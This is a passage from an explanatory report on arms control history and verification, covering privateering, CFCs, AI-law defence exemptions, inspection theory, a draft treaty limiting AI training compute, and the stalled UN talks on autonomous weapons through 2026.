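Privateering, unlike gas, had been a large business. A privateer was a private ship with a government licence to capture enemy merchant ships, and its owners and crew kept most of the proceeds. A country with few warships could use privateers to raid an enemy's trade at little public expense. In the War of 1812, American privateers captured more than a thousand British merchant ships.

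In April 1856 the powers that had just ended the Crimean War signed the Declaration of Paris. Its first article was "Privateering is and remains abolished", as quoted in the Civil War Encyclopedia's *United States Diplomacy, 1861*. The other three articles protected neutral trade and made blockades binding only if they were effective. States had to accept all four together. Britain gave up its old practice of seizing enemy goods from neutral ships, and in return removed a threat to its merchant fleet, the largest in the world. Nearly all the maritime nations soon joined, according to *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*.

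Privateering had once made some people rich, but by 1856 it had no lobby comparable to the Chemical Warfare Service. Britain and France had licensed no privateers in the Crimean War. Merchants who had once fitted out privateers lived by ordinary trade between wars, so no permanent company or service depended on the practice. Shipowners and insurers stood to lose from it whenever war broke out, which put much of the commercial interest on the side of the ban.

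#### Why the United States refused, then asked to join

The American government refused to join the ban on privateering because it had a small navy and expected to rely on armed merchant ships in a war. It argued that the ban would favour European powers, whose large navies could still capture merchant ships. Its suspicion was reasonable, because the declaration's makers intended to isolate the Americans and then force them to give up privateering, according to *‘That Moral League of Nations Against the United States’*, a chapter in a history of how the practice ended.

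In July 1856 US Secretary of State William Marcy offered to join the ban on privateering if the other powers would also protect all private property at sea, except contraband (goods such as arms, bound for an enemy). His offer suggests that profit was not the main American motive for keeping privateers, because they would have had almost nothing left to capture. The United States was willing to give up their earnings if Britain's navy gave up the same targets, but Britain would not agree.

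Five years later the Confederacy was the side with the small navy, so in April 1861 its president, Jefferson Davis, called for privateers to attack Northern shipping. Lincoln declared a blockade of Southern ports, and his secretary of state, William Seward, offered to join the declaration as it stood. Seward hoped that it would bind the South as part of the United States, and so oblige other countries to treat Southern privateers as outlaws. The American minister in Paris, William Dayton, reported in *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward* that Britain and France would accept only on the understanding that the agreement had no bearing on the American conflict. That condition defeated Seward's purpose, and he dropped the offer.

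The Union and Confederate governments' views of privateering depended on which side had the larger fleet. In the letter reproduced in Teaching American History's *Letter to William L. Dayton, Ambassador to France*, Seward told Dayton that the declaration was just and humane as far as it went. He also said that the United States had stayed out only because other nations had rejected its additional principle. But the United States dropped that condition just when an enemy took up privateering. Defenders of the Confederacy said that it had no navy and that its enemy's merchant ships covered the ocean, which was close to what the US government had said in 1856.

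Confederate privateering soon declined, partly because neutral ports would not admit the ships that privateers captured. The Confederacy relied more on raiders that its navy commanded, such as the *Alabama*, which took about 65 merchant ships. In 1863 Congress gave Lincoln the power to license privateers, but he never used it. The United States never formally joined the declaration, but in 1898 it announced that it would follow the declaration's rules in the war with Spain.

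Governments gave up privateering, a profitable and useful method of war, under the 1856 Declaration of Paris, and the ban held. But the declaration ended only the private business of raiding merchant ships. Navies could still do the raiding themselves, and later did far more of it with submarines.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science and lobbied against controls for more than a decade.

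Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties turned this limit into a ban by agreeing to stop production altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

By 1986 the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, and fewer firms would be able to make them. A ban would close a mature business that brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue and open a new one in which the company expected to do well.

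American firms had another reason to accept a treaty, because they feared that Washington would restrict CFCs at home while European competitors kept selling them. The competitor argument is usually made against a rule, but here it gave firms a reason to want one that bound everybody. The protocol also barred its parties from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, so a country could gain little by letting the others stop first.

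Profit only partly explains DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. The prospect of substitutes made the decision affordable, but new scientific evidence seems to have prompted it. On 4 March 1988, months after governments had signed the protocol, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not yet show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced its decision nine days later.

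American military specifications in effect required contractors to clean electronics with a CFC solvent, and many aircraft, tanks and ships carried halons, related chemicals that put out fires without harming the crew. The Pentagon helped to test other cleaning methods and changed its specifications. Halons were harder to replace, but the Montreal Protocol ended only new production and allowed the use of existing stocks, so the Pentagon kept a reserve for equipment that still needed them. Countries also had no reason to fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage by developing a better refrigerant.

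### Laws that leave defence out

When armed forces object to a rule, legislators can still pass it with a defence exemption, a clause that excludes military or national security uses. Exemptions are probably more common than outright defeats, because they satisfy the opponents with the strongest argument and let everyone else go ahead with the rule.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as building databases of faces by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and puts duties on the makers of other risky systems. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any organisation doing this work, including private contractors.

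The word "exclusively" prevents the exemption from covering every product an army buys. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, it must follow the Act when selling to the hospitals. If a ministry lends a military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. But a firm may sell a system for purely military use even if it could not lawfully sell that system to an employer or a shop.

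The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted only military systems. During the negotiations, national governments widened the exemption to include national security, which can cover much of an intelligence service's domestic work. They could point to the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state. The Act's preamble also states that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in military operations. Critics reply that a government can use the national security label to escape rules meant to protect its own citizens.

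The Council of Europe is a separate body of 46 countries that deals mainly with human rights. Its own AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has two such exemptions. Article 3 lets a state leave out activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law, and excludes national defence altogether. Lobbying is a poor explanation for the defence exemption, because the organisation's founding statute had already excluded defence from its work in 1949.

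The exemptions in these two laws left military uses of AI to other bodies, where the same governments may be slower to agree. They did not defeat a ban on military AI, because neither law set out to impose one. In the American compromise over the Geneva Protocol, by contrast, Ford's narrow exceptions allowed the United States to accept the rest of the rule after half a century outside the treaty.

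### Does profit matter once military value is held fixed?

Profit and military value often go together because governments pay well for useful weapons, so if a ban on a profitable weapon fails, either could be the reason. The lists of factors that Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth drew up from the history of arms control include military value but not profit. Profit may have no separate effect, or it may act earlier, by influencing how much military value officials believe a weapon has.

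The US Senate unanimously approved a ban on gas weapons in 1922, but defeated one with nearly the same wording in 1926. No military discovery in between had made gas much more valuable. The main changes were that the ban's opponents had organised and the administration had stopped trying to get it approved. This suggests that organised interests can affect the outcome even when military value stays the same.

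The comparison can't show how large that effect was, because the opposition grew while the administration's efforts shrank. The 1922 treaty also needed the agreement of only five countries, and senators were more wary of agreements made under the League of Nations, which the United States had refused to join. The organised opponents also had motives besides profit. The officers of the Chemical Warfare Service wanted to save their branch, and many of the chemists wanted to keep the standing the war had given them.

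Faith takes the gas campaign as evidence against Mills, because most Americans went on loathing gas despite what Fries told them. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that the military could control public opinion. But the Service needed only a little over a third of the Senate to block a ban, and it got that support while the public still favoured one.

A defence argument can succeed without profit behind it. Landmines are cheap and earn their makers little, but five governments left the mine treaty because they feared Russia. Profit is not always enough either, as privateering and CFCs show. Its direct influence on American legislators may be weaker than people assume. The political scientist James Lindsay concluded in 1990 that the policy views of members of Congress explained their votes on strategic nuclear weapons better than the money their constituents stood to gain.

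Profit probably matters most for weapons of middling value, when officers disagree about whether the country needs them. A manufacturer has little to add when nearly every general thinks a weapon essential, and will struggle to make a defence argument when nearly all of them think it useless. Officers disagreed about gas in 1926, so a well-run campaign could decide which of them the senators heard from. A handful of cases can't establish this pattern, but it would explain why profit seems so important in some disputes and irrelevant in others.

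#### Officials who believe what they say

Defenders of the armed forces object that talk of vested interests is unfair to people who mean what they say. Officials may share a manufacturer's view of the threat because the same evidence convinced them. According to Faith, Fries's officers believed that a ban would put the country at serious risk.

This is a good reply to a charge of corruption, but it doesn't show that the officials are right. People who think gas important are more likely to join a gas service and stay in it, where they work alongside others who agree. Officers can come to believe in gas sincerely without ever meeting a sceptic they respect. But having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false, and a firm that sells air defences may be right that bombers are coming.

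The Service's supporters said that ratifying the protocol would leave the army unready for gas warfare. The Senate did not ratify it, but the army was unready anyway. Bunn recounts that in February 1942 Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged the government to "keep our mouths shut" about gas, apparently because he doubted that American forces could retaliate if Japan used it. The Service's fear still had some basis. Frederick Brown, an army officer who studied the period, found that treaties against gas had given soldiers who disliked it an excuse not to prepare.

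A government can also ask officers who have nothing to gain from the weapon. The War and Navy departments had many such officers in 1926, but the White House never asked either department to make the case to the Senate.

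## Why does checking compliance stop agreements both sides would want?

A government that wants a ban, and has overruled the manufacturers and officers who oppose it, may still refuse to sign because it can't be sure the other side will comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the inspections meant to provide that assurance are often an obstacle to agreement themselves.

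Coe and Vaynman start from the cost of arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2 percent of everything it produced. When two rivals arm at the same pace, both spend money and neither gains on the other, so both would be better off agreeing to keep the same balance of power and saving the money. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, can't be the whole story, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side in to look. Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would catch cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other, yet states rarely allow such inspections.

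They argue that inspections reveal too much. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state (the builder) could build a new weapon in secret, and its rival (the watcher) can respond by attacking or by arming too. Under a deal, the builder gives up the weapon and the watcher concedes more in their dispute. The builder also decides whether to admit inspectors.

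Inspections have to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a secret programme costs 1 a year and has a 20 percent chance of producing the weapon in that year, and that having the weapon is worth 20 more to the builder than being caught. The temptation to cheat is then 0.2 × 20 − 1, which is 3. Suppose also that the most the watcher can offer for good behaviour is worth 5. The builder loses this reward if the weapon appears, since nobody can then deny the programme, or if the watcher detects the work first. If the chance of detection is *t*, the chance of losing the reward is 0.2 + 0.8*t*. Cheating stops paying when 5 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) is at least 3, so *t* has to be at least one-half. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the discount that the model applies to future gains.)

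As in the prisoner's dilemma, a ban needs a minimum chance of catching a cheat. There the chance was fixed, but here the builder can raise it by revealing more. The more the builder reveals, the more the watcher also learns about how to win a war or an arms race. Beyond some point the watcher would rather use that knowledge than keep the agreement, so the builder won't reveal that much. Suppose that point comes at a detection chance of 70 percent, and the minimum is 50 percent. Any level of inspection that gives a chance between the two will then support a deal. But if the builder's engineers improve, and their yearly chance of success rises from 20 to 25 percent, the minimum rises to about 73 percent. No level of inspection then satisfies both limits, although both governments would still prefer an agreement to an arms race.

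Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether the builder was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect detection, if the builder cheats, the watcher is no worse off than it would have been without a deal, and if the builder complies, both sides save the cost of arming. Fear of cheating can therefore stop an agreement only when something makes inspection dangerous.

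The danger of letting inspectors in depends largely on what else they could see at the site. The explosive material for nuclear bombs is made slowly, in a few large plants. Turning that material into a bomb is a smaller job, which engineers could do quickly at any of many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives tests. A ban on making the material therefore needs far less intrusive inspection than a ban on making it into bombs. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the nuclear deal between Iran and the United States provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

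The model also implies that a promise to have no nuclear weapons needs closer checking than a promise to have at most a hundred, because a few secret bombs change the balance much more when the other side has none. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans lasted better than partial rules because they were clearer. A ban is also clearer for inspectors, since finding a single banned weapon proves a violation. But when the weapon is powerful and easy to hide, a ban may require more inspection than governments will tolerate.

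### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to check that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Foreign intelligence services could not check this from outside the country. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected years later. By 1996 Iraq had suspended the programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it must have weapons to hide.

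Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

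This explains the obstruction well. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without the conflict between openness and security. That is harder to accept, because a government trying to overthrow Saddam may not have wanted any bargain that left him in power.

The great powers between the world wars offer a better comparison, because the same governments limited one kind of weapon but failed to limit others. They limited battleships without inspections because the ships were hard to hide and took years to build. The British Admiralty thought that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but not one large enough to matter. Armies and air forces were harder to check, because conscription made every man of military age a potential soldier and a factory could switch quickly from civil aircraft to bombers.

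Inspections might have settled these doubts. The Allies had inspected Germany intrusively after 1918, and both the British and the French thought the inspections had worked. France wanted them in any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain resisted because its reserves of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers were particularly afraid that France would find out how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth. The United States similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn of its defences in the Philippines.

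Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could instead have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies alone could then have policed the ban, because they would not have had to tell a farmer's lorry from an army's. But every country would have lost the use of its lorries and tractors.

Both superpowers understood the problem early in the Cold War. The CIA warned in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union conceal less but make the United States give away more. Most of the agreements the two sides reached covered weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on one in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites.

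The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the talks of 1980–83 the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have studied American stealth technology and radar. A second round of talks began in 1985. In 1986 the Americans turned to more limited inspections, and they later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders meanwhile came to believe that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect important secrets.

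That case supports the theory, but it also shows how hard the theory is to test. Inspection methods improved between 1983 and 1987, but Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how dangerous inspection was, perhaps partly because they had come to want a treaty. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the difficulty of checking did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

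### Which technologies are hardest to check?

Jane Vaynman has also worked with Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, explains their approach in *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI and arms control, by comparing missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in place and looks like nothing else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

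Vaynman and Volpe separate two features in this comparison. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much checking a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector is likely to see. They assessed both features for 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 episodes.

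| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of a deal. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many deals, which rely on spying or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some deals, often narrow or with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Almost no deals. |

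Nuclear power is dual-use, yet states let inspectors in. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But reactors and enrichment plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They accepted inspection anyway, partly because it would show Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

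Early satellites did few jobs, and American intelligence was fairly confident that it could recognise a weapon in orbit. But by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that close inspection of satellites could reveal too much about other American systems. The two countries therefore never turned the restraint they did show over these weapons into a treaty.

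The data fit the theory, though Vaynman and Volpe had to judge whether each technology scored high or low. Only two episodes fall in the most favourable group. The one agreement in the least favourable group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it. It is also hard to separate the effect of a technology from other causes. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress that the missiles had become easier to recognise, and both changes probably helped. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos.

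### Three inspections or seven?

Even when both sides accept inspections, they have to decide how many are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven.

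Some invented figures illustrate how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose instruments picked up 50 doubtful tremors a year in the Soviet Union, inspectors chose which ones to investigate at random, and visiting the site of a secret test always exposed it. Three visits a year would give a 6 percent chance of catching a single test, and seven would give 14 percent. If a country needed five tests to develop a new weapon, the chance of catching at least one would be about 28 percent with three visits and 55 percent with seven.

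Real inspectors would have chosen their sites more cleverly. But seismologists could not say whether a 28 percent risk of exposure would have deterred the Soviet government, or how much a few undetected tests would have harmed the United States. Daley likewise describes the two numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

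Opponents of a complete ban could also point out that a country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. How well this would hide the test depended on the rock, on whether engineers could dig a big enough hole unnoticed, and on what other traces the test would leave. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way and what a country would risk if others found out.

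An opponent who uses this method can't easily lose, because there is always another conceivable way to cheat. Senator McMahon's objection in 1949, that news of a Soviet hydrogen bomb test would come too late, was somewhat similar. Such objections aren't necessarily dishonest, and some expose serious faults in a treaty. A fair way to test them is to ask the objector beforehand what level of checking would be enough, since someone who can't name one is probably objecting to the ban itself.

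### Perhaps the two sides want different things

Trachtenberg (2025), a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that rivals such as the United States, Russia and China would not want the same agreement. He says the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so. More inspectors would not resolve this conflict. He cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. For example, the United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but it has no need to.

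Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American officials hoped that if both countries left their cities open to attack, the Soviet Union would have less reason to build more missiles. He says the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came afterwards. He argues that the Soviet Union signed to hold back American technology, and that its repeated cheating on other agreements shows it never shared American aims.

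Coe and Vaynman answer part of this. They assume that the two states are in conflict, but a state that wants military superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so opposed aims alone need not rule out a deal. However, they also assume that the rivals can settle any dispute by dividing what is at stake. A government that expects a new weapon to let it take everything may see no reason to accept a share, and one that values weapons for their own sake, as Jervis thought some did, gains less by not building them.

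The difficulty of checking better explains why the same enemies limited some weapons and not others. If opposed aims had been decisive, the United States and the Soviet Union should have failed to limit missiles as well as anti-satellite weapons. Trachtenberg's view fits China better. China has built up its nuclear forces without agreeing to limit them, even though missiles in silos are among the easiest weapons to count from space, so checking does not seem to be the main obstacle there.

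### Checking limits on AI

A ban on AI is much harder to define than the ban on gas that soldiers understood in 1939, since "AI" might cover a spellchecker as well as a system that plans attacks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, drafted a treaty for the most advanced systems. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore regulates things that people can measure, mainly computer chips and the amount of calculation developers do with them.

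Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail. They think inspectors won't be able to tell military systems from civilian ones without examining their inner workings, and that states won't allow this because so many other systems will rely on AI. This is a forecast rather than a finding from their data, because they counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, which left AI out of their 24 technologies.

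The hardware is easier to detect. Developers train an advanced AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data. The chips need power and cooling, and they come from few suppliers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

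Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a company has broken a limit on training may need to know how many chips it has, how it connects them and what it uses them for, which a rival army or company would also like to know.

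#### What the draft agreement would forbid

Whether or not governments would want such a treaty, the draft is detailed enough to show what checking compliance would involve. The treaty would begin with the United States and China and aim to bring in every other country. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetical operations used in training.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
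| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve, and only with listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

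The new treaty body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. People could also keep using existing models. But the ban would cover training runs smaller than ones developers had already completed by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to support the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

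Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters at declared sites and register them. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity and heat, and rerun a sample of the work to check the owner's description of it. If they could not check what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues considered stopping chip production and destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a cheat needed to build superintelligence. This would have ended many harmless uses, as a ban on every motor vehicle between the wars would have done, and they decided that monitoring was feasible enough to avoid it.

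The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. That is far more than the seven Washington sought in 1963. But every member of an executive council must consent to each inspection, and the council at first consists only of the United States and China. On this wording, either country could veto an inspection of itself. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence services for the missing evidence.

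Foreign inspectors might also have less physical access to the most sensitive data centres, including those of militaries and intelligence agencies, and rely more on automatic monitoring. The limits would still apply to these sites, but checking would be weaker where a suspicious rival would most want to look. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might think this arrangement unfair.

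The register of clusters would also show a rival where to strike. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because countries could disable the chips quickly if someone broke the agreement, and the draft permits sabotage or military attack as a last resort. A defence ministry that used the same data centres for its own work might well see the register as a list of targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the register makes both cheating and compliance riskier.

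#### When the same calculation buys more

A limit on battleship tonnage stayed meaningful for years because a ton of steel did not quickly become more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year as methods improve. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could then spend a week training a model that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

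The treaty body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues call undesirable even if it is possible. They propose slowing progress by restricting research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Some breakthroughs also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design most AI developers now use, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

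Checking compliance with a research ban is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make some monitoring feasible. But they concede that a handful of people working on a different approach to AI might need only common computers, which would give satellites nothing to detect.

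Daley points out that newer models can also become more capable without a new training run, by doing more calculation when they answer a question. He defends limits on training as workable for now but doubts they will remain so.

#### Better monitoring as better spying

Daley thinks technology can only partly solve the problem, because the tools that find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the evidence of a permitted one. Technology might still let governments check more while intruding less. For instance, chips might produce a cryptographic proof that they had stayed within a limit without revealing what they had calculated.

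He has in mind a milder agreement than the draft treaty, in which China and the United States would tell each other about large training runs but could still carry them out. But a series of these reports might show how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine this information with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and store it all until a better AI system could learn more from it. A government deciding what to reveal therefore has to guess what its rival will be able to work out years later.

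Daley expects the difficulties to make each other worse. A country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home and abroad then use that doubt to demand closer checks, which increases the fear of spying. His argument is based on earlier arms control, since no AI agreement of this kind exists yet to test it. The process can also be reversed, as in the missile talks of the 1980s, when a less intrusive inspection plan made both governments more willing to accept inspectors.

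His main proposal is to build monitoring systems similar to the sensor at the missile plant's exit. They would show whether a country is complying, reveal as little else as possible, and let that country see what they have collected. Researchers have managed something like this for six narrow tasks, but not for a whole agreement against a hostile government. He would also have experts from both sides test ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that opponents of a deal could not start a new technical dispute whenever one came close.

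For nuclear tests, an international group of scientists spent two decades working out and trying methods that later became part of the checking system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley doubts there will be that much time for AI. Checks on AI would also have to work during training, because finding the data centre after someone has finished and copied the model would be too late.

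## What happened to the attempt to ban autonomous weapons?

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not yet agreed on any binding ones. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Once someone switches it on, it strikes whatever its sensors match to a stored target description. The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews explains.

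Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it works. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot decides when to fire. A weapon can also be autonomous without using AI, and an antipersonnel mine nearly fits the definition. A software change could allow a drone that used to wait for its operator's approval to attack without it. An inspector could not detect that change by looking at the aircraft, so a rule requiring human approval would be hard to check.

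Campaigners now ask for a narrower ban than a complete one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to forbid autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those designed or used to attack people, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The ICRC would restrict the rest. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could probably stay in service under such rules.

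### From 2014 to the Geneva conference of 2026

The talks take place among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In a 2018 round, 26 of the 88 participating countries opposed autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel did not support those 26, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. By the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, 68 states were calling for a legal instrument, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*.

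That conference gave a group of government experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (Arms Control Association, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). In 2023 the parties extended the work to 2026, again without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots suspected that the long mandate was meant to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

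On 5 September 2026 all 128 parties accepted the experts' text, which defined the weapons and set out elements of a possible instrument. They had made concessions to reach agreement. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

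The Seventh Review Conference, which was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia stopped it from adopting an agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The chair had to cancel several formal meetings. Later in the week the Russian delegation demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

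Delegates reached a deal on 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be binding. In 2021 they had been told to work on "possible measures", and after five years of talks delegates agreed that there should be a document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

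### Who wanted what

Roughly 100 states supported binding rules at the conference. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed a mandate to negotiate and wanted a treaty within a year. The United States offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

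Opposition extended beyond those three countries. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, which are all developing weapons that use AI, preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. France also sought support for a compromise that mixed binding and non-binding parts.

China's position is less clear. It abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in October 2026, yet Antena 3 lists it, along with Iran and Ukraine, among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one in November. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position one of "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China risks little by sounding willing while Russia and the United States are refusing.

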